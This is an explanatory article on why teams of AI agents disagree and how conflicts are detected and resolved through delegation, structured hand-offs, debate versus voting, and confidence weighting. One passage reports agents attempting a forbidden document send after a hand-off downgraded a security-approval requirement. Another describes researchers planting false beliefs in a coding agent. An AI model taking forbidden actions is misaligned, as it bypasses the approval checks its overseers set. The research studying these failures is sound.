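# How teams of AI agents resolve disagreements

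## Why collaborating AI agents reach conflicting conclusions

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps. It calls a tool (such as a web search, a file reader or a program it has just written), reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. An agent team is two or more agents that work on the same task and can pass results to one another or to a lead agent that coordinates them. AI companies offer such teams for programming and research, and the agents often return answers that cannot all be right. Sometimes a judge, which is a person or model that did not propose any of the answers, then picks one.

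Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for agent teams in the company's programming tool, contains a handy case. Users report that an app exits after one message when it should stay connected. The manual's suggestion is to start five agents on rival theories and have them try to disprove each other, because a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking. Three agents are enough for an illustration. Suppose they report as follows:

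- Agent A has read the source code. It concludes that the loop that waits for messages ends after its first pass.
- Agent B has read the network log. It concludes that the server hangs up after its first reply, and that the program quits because the connection has gone.
- Agent C has read the error reports. It concludes that saving the first message to disk fails, and that the failure kills the program.

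All three explanations fit the complaint, and two could be true at once, since a program can have both a badly written loop and an unreliable server. But a developer trying to fix the bug has no reason yet to start with one rather than another.

### Where the conflicts come from

Chance alone can produce a conflict. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, and uses them to draw one token at random. Raising $T$, the "temperature", makes unlikely tokens come up more often. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token instead, but even that does not guarantee the same output twice, according to *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), because results can vary with how the server batches requests.

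Copies of one model can reach conflicting conclusions even when given the same prompt, because the model's output can vary between runs. In a chatbot, this variation mostly changes the wording. An agent acts on what it writes, so an early difference can change which file it opens, and that file affects everything it concludes later. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on the subject, gives the example of a coding agent that receives the same bug report twice and inspects different files, writes different tests or designs a different fix.

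Chance can change a verdict even when the same model repeats the same task. *ARIA* (2026), a system of agents that tests car infotainment screens, ran six scenarios five times each with the same model. Of the 30 runs, 25 matched the most common outcome for their scenario and 24 were correct. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict, although one scenario with deep menus produced all three possible outcomes (working, faulty and error). The test covered only six scenarios, and a yes-or-no check on a screen leaves agents little room to give different answers.

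Open-ended reasoning leaves more room for agents to disagree. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two copies of ChatGPT try to solve a child's puzzle. They have to count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy computed 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The other set up the wrong equation, resorted to trial and error and answered 225.

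Agents have a better reason to disagree when they have seen different evidence. Each agent in one of Anthropic's coding teams has its own context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, and the lead agent's earlier conversation does not carry over to the others. If Agent A never saw the network log and Agent B never saw the code, swapping files might end their dispute in a minute. Two agents that have read the same log and still disagree need another way to resolve their dispute.

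*DiscoUQ* (2026) presents a method for telling these situations apart. Five agents answer a question, and if they disagree, another call to the same model scores how far the majority and the minority cite the same facts. It also labels whether their reasoning diverged at the initial framing, in the middle steps, or only at the conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that access to information matters more than team size. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared team designs on the same questions, changing one factor at a time. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. These figures measure failures rather than disagreements, so they are only indirect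 evidence, but adding agents does little to help a team that lacks the relevant document.

Agents may also run on different underlying models, which have learned different things. *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested programming teams with three coders on the same model, then switched two of the coders to two other models. Teams that started with LLaMA or InternLM solved more problems after the change. Teams that started with Qwen, the best of the three models to begin with, did slightly worse.

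The same researchers then planted a false belief in a single coder, for instance that the Python function for removing duplicates is "distinct()" rather than "set()". Contrary to their expectations, this had almost no effect on performance. The Qwen team's success rate was 71.46% without the planted belief and between 70.98% and 71.71% with it, depending on the planting method. The teams tended to write code that avoided the disputed function, but performance collapsed once there were enough false beliefs. All three models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and stronger ones may behave differently.

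A team that mixes models will probably disagree more, which can be useful. A team of identical agents can disagree too little. Pitre and colleagues found that single-model teams had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but failed more often to recover from a mistake, which they interpreted as a sign of shared blind spots. When several agents tend to make mistakes on the same questions, their errors are said to be correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

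Giving agents different roles also makes them disagree, even when nothing else differs. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) had agents in three roles score options in healthcare operations. Before the agents communicated, all 12 measures of the difference between roles were clearly above zero. Designers often want this effect. For example, one of the five agents in *DiscoUQ* has instructions to play devil's advocate.

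Finally, agents can reach conflicting conclusions when their instructions are ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that gave its helpers little more than a request to research the semiconductor shortage. One helper looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Reports like these can appear to contradict each other when they are about different years.

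Problems of this kind seem to be common. Cemri and colleagues examined more than 200 tasks in seven team frameworks. In one breakdown, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, attributes about 42% of the failures to how people had specified the task or the system, for example with unclear roles. It attributes about 37% to misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or context that one agent never passed on. Instructions can also be incompatible because agents take them from several sources, including the operator, the user, tool results and saved memory, as *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) points out.

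Some apparent disagreement between agents comes from ambiguous material or from how the disagreement is measured. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts that people had also labelled. In the more reliable datasets, the models' agreement with a third person averaged about 0.89 on texts where two people agreed and 0.66 where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided people. When careful people cannot agree on what a passage means, a split between agents accurately reflects that ambiguity.

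*Doc2CI* (2026) compares models at writing the configuration files that build and test software automatically. In 51 of the 86 cases where the models' scores differed widely, the gap arose because the reference answer was a fragment of a file and the low-scoring models had written a complete and often valid file around it. Only one case came from a description that allowed several correct answers. *Doc2CI* advises finding the cause first, because the right response depends on it. Consulting several models makes sense when there are several defensible readings, picking the better model when the models differ in ability, and fixing the scoring when the gap is a scoring artefact.

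### What is true and what to do

Even if the three agents accept Agent B's explanation that the server closes the connection, they can still disagree about whether to ship a version tonight that reconnects automatically or hold the release until someone repairs the server. A log or an experiment could settle their first dispute, which was about a fact. This new dispute depends on how much harm a delay would do, how bad a hidden fault would be, and whose interests count for more, so further facts may narrow it without settling it.

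Agents rarely say what kind of disagreement they are having, but comparing their written reasoning can help identify it. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) studies content moderation, where each agent must decide whether to keep or remove a post. It separately records each agent's written reasoning, decision, confidence, and the set of values it represents, then averages the similarity of the reasoning over all pairs of agents. If two agents describe a post in nearly the same terms but reach opposite decisions, they probably weigh the same facts differently. If their reasoning has little in common, they may be looking at different facts. This is a rough guide at best, since two arguments can be worded almost identically and still differ on the fact that matters.

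When agents disagree about facts, convergence might mean that one of them has learned something, but when each agent is there to represent a priority, it may only mean that a priority has dropped out of the discussion. In the healthcare study, the agents' role descriptions stayed the same, yet after the agents exchanged arguments, only one of the 12 role differences was still clearly above zero, and three had reversed.

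### What a team can do about a conflict

Someone has to notice a disagreement before it can be resolved. If a lead agent merges three agents' reports on why an app exits into one summary ("the app exits because of problems with the message loop, the server and the disk"), the developer never learns that the agents gave conflicting explanations.

Once the agents know they disagree, each can read the others' findings and then defend or revise its own. They can also look for a decisive test, one whose result depends on which answer is right. In this case, they can connect the program to a stand-in server that never hangs up. If the program stays open, Agent B was right. If it still exits after one message, the hang-up cannot be the whole cause, and running the program again with saving switched off helps distinguish between Agent A's theory and Agent C's.

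Voting takes little effort, but three agents with three different answers will tie, and the team would then have to add agents or persuade one to switch to get a majority. Where no test is available, the team can record the disagreement as open, with each position and its evidence, or escalate the question to a person or a higher authority, such as a colleague who recently changed the server settings. A team can take these steps in any order and skip most of them. For example, there is little point in arguing when a test would take two minutes.

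### Two procedures called debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures with different aims. In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. It succeeds if the final answer is right, so an agent should drop its own answer for a better one. In oversight debate, AI debaters argue against each other before a judge who is weaker or less informed than they are, and it succeeds if the judge decides correctly. For the faulty app, a multi-agent debate would have all three agents pool their findings and revise their answers. An oversight debate might have Agents A and B argue before a manager who cannot read code, and researchers would measure how often such managers back the right cause.

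Oversight debate came first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Switching to a new line of argument counts as conceding. After training, the system can answer without holding a debate.

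Team debate became popular with two papers in May 2023. Du and colleagues had copies of one model read each other's answers and then answer again. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) observed that a model asked to reconsider its own answer rarely changes it, so they told a second agent to disagree. They also used a judge, but their method still counts as team debate because the judge's task was to produce a better translation or a correct sum from the exchange.

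Most later work on teams uses a few designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies collected up to July 2025 and counted 151 distinct approaches. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of these approaches, and a judge decides in 39.1%. In 81.5%, all the agents run on the same model, which is the arrangement most prone to correlated errors.

The survey's figures for how a debate ends have a smaller base. Only 97 of the approaches set out a definite procedure, and the percentages refer to those:

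| How the team arrives at one answer | Approaches | Share of the 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45 | 46.4% |
| Consensus (discussion until all agree, usually with a cap on rounds) | 20 | 20.6% |
| A judge weighs the arguments | 13 | 13.4% |
| Scoring or ranking the answers | 10 | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5 | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4 | 4.1% |

Majority vote is by far the most common method, but less than a third of the approaches use it (45 of 151). Motger and colleagues define resolution as ending with a single answer, so their survey cannot show how often teams leave a question open. Agents whose role is to check facts or test outputs appear in 6% of the approaches.

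## Making sure disagreements are noticed

A person or an agent can notice a conflict only if they see both claims, and in a team, often no one does. Suppose a buyer has agents review the documents of a company it wants to acquire. The lead agent divides the folders among several worker agents, which report back to it. One worker reads a loan agreement that puts last year's revenue at $40 million, and another reads board minutes that put it at $46 million. Each figure looks ordinary on its own. If either worker leaves its figure out of its report, the lead agent sees at most one of them, so nobody argues about the difference, tests it or takes it to a person.

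### From the document to the lead agent

A worker agent has only the information the lead agent puts in the assignment, so errors can arise before the worker opens any document. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), lead agents handing out simple web searches often added false details. One lead needed the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but told its worker to look for a film. Leads also leave out necessary details. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where a lead agent delegates coding, the lead had a required field name but never passed it on in 29 of 292 projects. Among the compliance review projects, those with this omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

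Next, the worker has to find the figure and include it in its report. In Stojanovska and colleagues' system, workers returned only a final answer, so a lead might never be told that a website had refused access, and would then keep sending requests that failed for the same reason.

If the report is then summarized again, more is lost. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents play small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a 300-character note for the next. Compared with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything, the chains lost 19% to 48% of what the model gained from experience. The length limit caused some of this loss, but most of it came from basing each note on the previous one. In the games with the largest losses, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss when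 the writer could consult the full record of earlier games. This requires the writer to reread the whole record each time.

A finding can also become weaker as it is passed on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that correctly reports that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it out. The hand-off mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. Repeated compression weakened 97.2% of such requirements.

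Finally, the lead agent has to act on the reports it receives. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, one lead received the correct year for a novel, 2016, noticed that it conflicted with its own mistaken memory of 2022, and concluded that the worker was wrong. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, single agents with direct access to web search answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for teams that had to delegate. On older facts, both scored 77%. The four models date from 2025, so newer ones may delegate better.

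### A test with planted conflicts

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed conflicting figures through all of these steps in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They used 11 legal tasks in which agents review a company's documents and write a report on warning signs. In each task, they picked five to seven numbers that recur across the documents and changed them in some folders but not others, creating 73 conflicts. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anything was wrong.

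GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with the same budget. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read the documents itself, delegate, or both. In the third, the lead could not open any of the documents and had to delegate to workers, who each read a separate set. There were 438 chances to catch a conflict under each arrangement (73 conflicts, two runs, three models).

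The researchers calculated what they call pair recall at each stage $t$:

$$R^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\{A_i, B_i\} \subseteq E_i^t\right]$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two versions of a number, $E_i^t$ is the set of versions that appear anywhere in that stage's material, and $N$ is 438. The bracket equals 1 if both versions are in $E_i^t$ and 0 otherwise. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the final report flagged the conflict and compared the two figures accurately.

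| Share of the 438 cases | One agent | Lead may delegate | Lead must delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers' reports contain both | no workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The lead (or single agent) has both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contains both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flags the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

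Teams that were forced to delegate found more of the evidence but caught fewer conflicts. The largest loss came when the workers wrote their reports. Together, the workers had read both figures in 301 cases, but their reports included both in only 106 (35.2%).

This loss is better established than the fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2%, which amounts to 13 cases. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points with each GPT model but rose by 2.1 with Haiku. Even without delegation, many conflicts went unreported. The single agent had both figures in its context half the time but flagged only about a third of the conflicts it could have.

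Delegation seems to help agents notice a conflict when one worker sees both conflicting figures, and to hurt when no worker does. In 111 cases under forced delegation, one worker had read both figures. Teams flagged 34.2% of these conflicts, while single agents flagged 22.5% of the same ones. In another 190 cases, different workers had read the two figures, and teams flagged 10.0% of the conflicts, compared with 18.9% for single agents.

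The final report often failed to mention a conflict even when the lead had received both figures. It flagged the conflict 72.2% of the time when one worker supplied both figures, but only 17.1% of the time when they came from different workers, though the second rate is based on just 35 cases. A likely reason is that a worker that reports both figures has often noticed the conflict already, so the lead only has to repeat it. When the figures are in separate reports, the lead has to notice the conflict itself.

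Zhang and colleagues advise designers to let the workers' documents overlap and to let the lead open the sources. Optional delegation, which allowed both, had the highest detection rate with all three models. However, the two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and the workers' reports contained both conflicting figures in only one of 146 cases for each model. Their leads did nearly all the useful reading themselves. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much overlap alone would help, and overlap adds to the cost because two agents read the same pages.

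### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents that talk to each other without going through a lead can also miss a disagreement. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a group decision in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while facts known only to single members would reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985. According to *Consilience* (2026), a later review of such studies found that human groups spend much more time on what everybody knows than on what only one person knows.

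*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) contains a clear case. Four agents must choose a warehouse for supplies. All of them know that Central Depot is near a highway and has modern loading facilities. Each also has one private fact:

- Agent 1: half of Bayview Warehouse's roof is gone.
- Agent 2: floodwater threatens the foundation of Central Depot.
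- Agent 3: Central Depot no longer has a working backup generator.
- Agent 4: only Hilltop Storage has all the staff it needs.

Hilltop is the right choice, but Agents 3 and 4 never mentioned their facts, and all four agents chose Bayview, which has only half a roof. After the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to share information, the agents shared both facts in the first round, and by the fifth round Agent 1 was recommending Hilltop.

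Stronger models have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile experiment in which groups of four Claude agents discussed two options and voted, in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property. Each model completed 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if most of its votes went to the better option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so discussion without the private facts misled most of these models.

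A group of agents may fail because its members never state their facts, or because they state them and the group ignores them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests these explanations with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which agents must pool the facts each holds to find the right answer. Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The agents could use the facts once they had them. When every agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

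Simply instructing agents to share all information helped less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 points to accuracy in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven. Agents can easily share everything when each holds only a handful of facts, as in these tasks. But an agent that has read 500 pages cannot paste them all into a message, and if it chooses what to share, it may leave out the fact that matters.

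Some agents notice a conflict but don't mention it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) looks for this by asking each agent for both a private and a public recommendation.

### Independent first drafts

Disagreements also disappear when agents read each other's answers before working out their own. In the failed discussions that Pitre and colleagues analysed, reasoning errors were most common in the first round, while consensus errors rose in the second, after the agents had seen one another's answers. Agents agreed prematurely in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones.

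When agents speak in turn, the problem begins even earlier, because only the first speaker answers independently. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one strong agent in a team with two weaker ones and recorded what each would have answered alone. When the strong agent and the weaker ones would have disagreed and the team adopted one of their answers, it chose the strong agent's 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first, but only 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy changed less, from 68.8% when the strong agent spoke first to 66.4% when it spoke last.

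The obvious remedy is to have every agent answer before reading anything from the others. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) calls this All-Agents Drafting. In the paper's usual set-up, the first of three agents proposed a solution and the others tended to refine it. With All-Agents Drafting, each agent wrote its own solution in the first round, before normal discussion. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, rose by a reported 3.3 points on average across seven ways of reaching a decision, though the averages in one of the paper's tables imply 4.5 points. In a stricter version, Collective Improvement, the agents also didn't converse in later rounds and saw only the solutions from the previous round. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points.

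These gains were measured on one set of questions with a small model, Llama 3 8B. But the method adds little computation or delay, because every agent speaks in the first round anyway and the agents can write their drafts at the same time. The drawback is that the second agent can't immediately build on the first one's work. The larger benefit may be that differing drafts leave a record of the disagreement, even if all the agents agree later.

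Telling agents to be more critical made their answers about as varied as Collective Improvement did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

### Comparing claims instead of conclusions

Independent drafts reveal a conflict only if someone compares the right parts of them. For example, two reviewers can both conclude that a company is a sound purchase while relying on different revenue figures, and comparing their conclusions alone would miss the discrepancy.

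Passing on conclusions can also hide the evidence behind them. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested ways for four agents to communicate on HiddenBench. When messages carried conclusions drawn from partial facts, the agents that received them adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. Methods that forwarded the facts did much better. Their accuracy reached 95.9% with a 27-billion-parameter model, higher than that of a single agent with all the facts and the same computing budget.

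Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, describe a procedure that compares reasoning claim by claim:

1. Each agent writes out its solution.
2. A model breaks each solution into an ordered list of single claims.
3. If the final answers differ, a model finds the earliest claim on which the solutions conflict.
4. The agents debate only that claim and the reasoning that led to it.
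5. The system accepts the corrected claim if it still addresses the question and its supporting quotations appear word for word in the source. The agents then continue from there.

The method beat the best conventional alternative for all ten models tested, by 1.3 to 6.5 points on average over four sets of questions. It needs extra model calls to extract, locate and check claims. It also stops at once if the final answers agree, so it would miss the difference between the two reviewers' revenue figures.

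*ConflictScore* (2026) splits a report into separate claims and looks for documents that support or contradict each one, rather than checking the claims against other agents' answers. In its example, one document supported a claim and five contradicted it, and a rewrite then included the opposing view. The method takes more computation as the number of claims and documents grows. Comparing 200 claims with one another would take 19,900 comparisons, so a practical system would first have to group them by subject, and it would miss conflicts between claims in different groups.

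Teams can also have workers fill in a structured list instead of writing free text. The record in *Omni-Decision* (2026), a system that answers questions about video and other media, has separate fields for open questions, facts still needed, confirmed evidence with its source, and unresolved conflicts. Evidence that such forms help is mixed. Sun and colleagues added four fields to damaged hand-offs: a stop label, the missing requirement, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. The next agent then recognised the requirement in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. However, the researchers filled in the fields themselves, using the correct record. Liu told agents to keep their own list of what was confirmed, ruled out and open, and this changed little. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on privacy rules in which a fixed data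 format did not reliably beat free text.

These results are consistent with each other if a form preserves only what its writer already knows is important. A worker that has seen only the $40 million figure has no conflict to enter. A form would help more if it required every worker to list certain facts, such as revenue, dates and parties, whether or not they look interesting. That makes reports longer, and someone has to guess which facts will matter.

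### Asking for contrary evidence

Another approach is to make every agent look for reasons why the current favourite might be wrong. Li and colleagues tested a short procedure in which, for two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be incorrect. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On the same 18 tasks as before, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Nobody told the agents that they held different information, which makes this more realistic than forcing them to disclose everything. But the researchers built every task around a popular wrong answer, so the experiment did not measure how often the required objections would mislead a team whose favourite was right.

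Appointing one dissenter gave less consistent results. On a smaller set of tasks, telling one of four agents to take an adversarial stance raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Rules about what to report also depend on agents recognizing what they should report. Stojanovska and colleagues told worker agents to tell the lead agent when a search failed, and accuracy improved only a little.

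### Different models and different sources

None of these measures can expose an error that all the agents share. If they all misread a contract in the same way, their reports will match. Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of a software project the same name.

Using models from different companies makes the answers less alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found lower correlation in mixed teams on all three sets of questions it tested. The size of the reduction depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models and found that their scores were positively correlated on a route-planning problem (0.38 to 0.50) and negatively correlated on a task involving molecules (−0.20 to −0.45). A designer would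 have to measure this on the task at hand, and a mixed team is more work to run.

A mixed team may also discover a disagreement and then settle on the wrong answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) paired small models from different families. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team of copies of its better model. In the worst case, on hard arithmetic problems, a mixed team that debated scored 33.7%, while copies of the better model scored 58.8%. The mixed debates also used two to three times as many tokens as having each agent check its own work.

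When the team's documents are incomplete, using different sources may help more than using different models, given how much retrieval reduced failures in Pitre and colleagues' comparisons. Different sources help only if they are independent. If five web pages copy one press release, an agent that counts them as five confirmations will become more confident without having any more evidence.

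## What happens when agents argue over several rounds

Once agents know that they disagree, they can argue about it in a multi-agent debate. Teams that do this are usually more accurate than a single agent. But a team of five also makes five attempts at the question, and taking the most common of five independent answers improves accuracy without any debate. It is therefore more useful to compare debate with an immediate vote, and debate does much less well against a vote than against a single agent.

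### The procedure

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Every agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with the answers from the previous round, including its own.
3. All the agents write new answers at the same time, so nobody reads an answer from the current round.
4. The team repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
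5. The most common final answer wins.

Debate designs differ in which agents read each other's answers. In a decentralized debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In a sparse debate, each agent reads the answers of only a few others. In a centralized debate, a single agent collects the answers and writes the updated answer.

Debates also differ in how much of each answer the agents see. In *The Cost of Consensus*, each of ten agents saw its nine peers' answers, their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of their reasoning, with the most confident peer first. The order mattered, because agents leaned towards the first peer listed as well as towards the majority.

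A fixed number of rounds wastes effort on easy questions, so some systems decide during the debate when to stop. *HCP-MAD* (2026) has two agents debate and stops if they agree. If they keep swapping answers, or if each keeps repeating its own, it ends the debate and passes the question to a later stage.

Morandi (2026) used a statistical stopping rule in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. After each round, another model scores how far the agents have converged, and the debate ends once the accumulated scores are strong enough evidence that they have or have not converged. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit because the scores could not distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. The rule reached 94.2% accuracy at 2.1 times the cost of a fixed five-round debate, which reached 93.8%.

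### Why a round may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. They treat an agent's belief as a tally. If the tally has $a$ counts for the right answer out of $A$ in total, the agent gives the right answer with probability $p = a/A$. It then reads $n$ answers and adds one count for each. If the agents who wrote those answers are right with average probability $\bar{p}$, the reader can expect $n\bar{p}$ of the new counts to favour the right answer. Its expected new belief is

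$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{a + n\bar{p}}{A + n} = \frac{Ap + n\bar{p}}{A + n}$$

If $\bar{p} = p$, this equals $p$. The agent's expected belief after the round is the same as before it.

For example, an agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 against has $p = 0.6$. It reads two peers' answers, each of which is also right with probability 0.6.

| Peers who are right | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
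|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.36 | 5/7 |
| One | 0.48 | 4/7 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 3/7 |

The probability-weighted average of the three outcomes is (3 + 1.2)/7 = 0.6. The agent may well end the round more confident in the right answer or in a wrong one, but these possibilities cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

The result depends on three assumptions:

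- The peers are on average exactly as likely to be right as the agent reading them. Identical agents that all read the same answers meet this condition, and since they all make the same update, they meet it again in the next round.
- Every answer adds one count, however good or bad the argument for it.
- Agents learn only from each other's answers. They do not run a test or find their own mistakes between rounds.

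When an agent reads answers from stronger peers, its belief in the right answer rises. But those peers are reading answers from a weaker agent, which can lower their own belief in the right answer. Choi and colleagues extend the proof to agents that differ, using a measure of the group's collective belief that also stays constant on average.

Voting, unlike debate, can improve accuracy because it combines separate attempts. If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, a majority of them is right with probability 0.68. Debate leaves each agent's chance of being right at 0.6 on average but makes their answers more alike, so voting afterwards improves accuracy less.

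Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and an immediate vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same three averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The agents' individual accuracy stayed about the same from round to round, as the theory predicts.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On simple arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% by voting but only 67% after three rounds of decentralized debate, below the 81% for a single agent. On common-sense questions, debate scored 85.7% and voting 83.0%.

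The researchers also tried to make debate favour right answers. When they locked in any right answer an agent gave, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. They also tried two more practical rules: agents either kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority, or copied the majority 30% of the time. These rules raised accuracy to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below what the team would have scored by voting at the start.

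*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses a simpler model to show when another round is likely to do harm. It assumes that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability $r$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $w$, regardless of what its peers say. If a share $p$ of the agents is right, another round changes that share by $(1-p)r - pw$ on average. The share is therefore expected to rise only while $p$ is below $r/(r+w)$, and to fall when $p$ is above it.

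In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen2.5-7B agents working on hard arithmetic problems corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of their right ones. By this formula, debate helps them until about 73% of agents are right. Ministral-3-8B agents corrected 10.7% and abandoned 70.0%, so debate helps them only until 13% are right.

### Confidence, variety and checking

The tally model also suggests ways to improve debate, such as giving more weight to more confident answers. Suppose that in the example above, a right peer adds 1.5 counts and a wrong one adds 0.5, because right peers tend to be more confident. The expected belief then rises from 0.6 to about 0.66. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that weighting by confidence produces an upward drift whenever more confident answers are more often right.

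Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so asking them how confident they are may not help. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained agents to report confidence accurately and to use one another's reports. Part of the reward was proportional to $\log c$ if the agent was right and $\log(1-c)$ if it was wrong, where $c$ is its stated confidence. Under this rule, an agent that is right 70% of the time does best by reporting 0.7.

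With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained debaters scored 91.1% on a set of science questions, compared with 88.0% for voting and 88.2% for ordinary debate. On school maths problems they scored 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for voting and 84.7% for ordinary debate. In maths, then, the training recovered the accuracy lost in ordinary debate but barely improved on voting.

Another approach is to start with more varied answers. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and picked the five that differed most. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Agents are more likely to reach the right answer in debate if one of them has already proposed it, though this method does not change how they update their beliefs.

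Accuracy improved on most of the question sets. But on MMLU as a whole, the varied start did worse than voting for both models (74.3% against 76.4% with Qwen), probably because picking for variety discards right answers when most of the ten answers are right. Variety and confidence together raised Qwen's maths score to 93.2%. All these debates used far more computation than the vote, so they do not show that debate is the better use of computation.

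Other ways of adding variety have not worked as well. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small and medium-sized open models and gave some of the agents personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Personas lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the three personas were nearly identical (7.3 points on common-sense questions), so variety did not cause the drop. Varying the sampling temperature made no difference. In 80 teams that combined three different models, debate scored 1.0 point lower than a vote among the same models.

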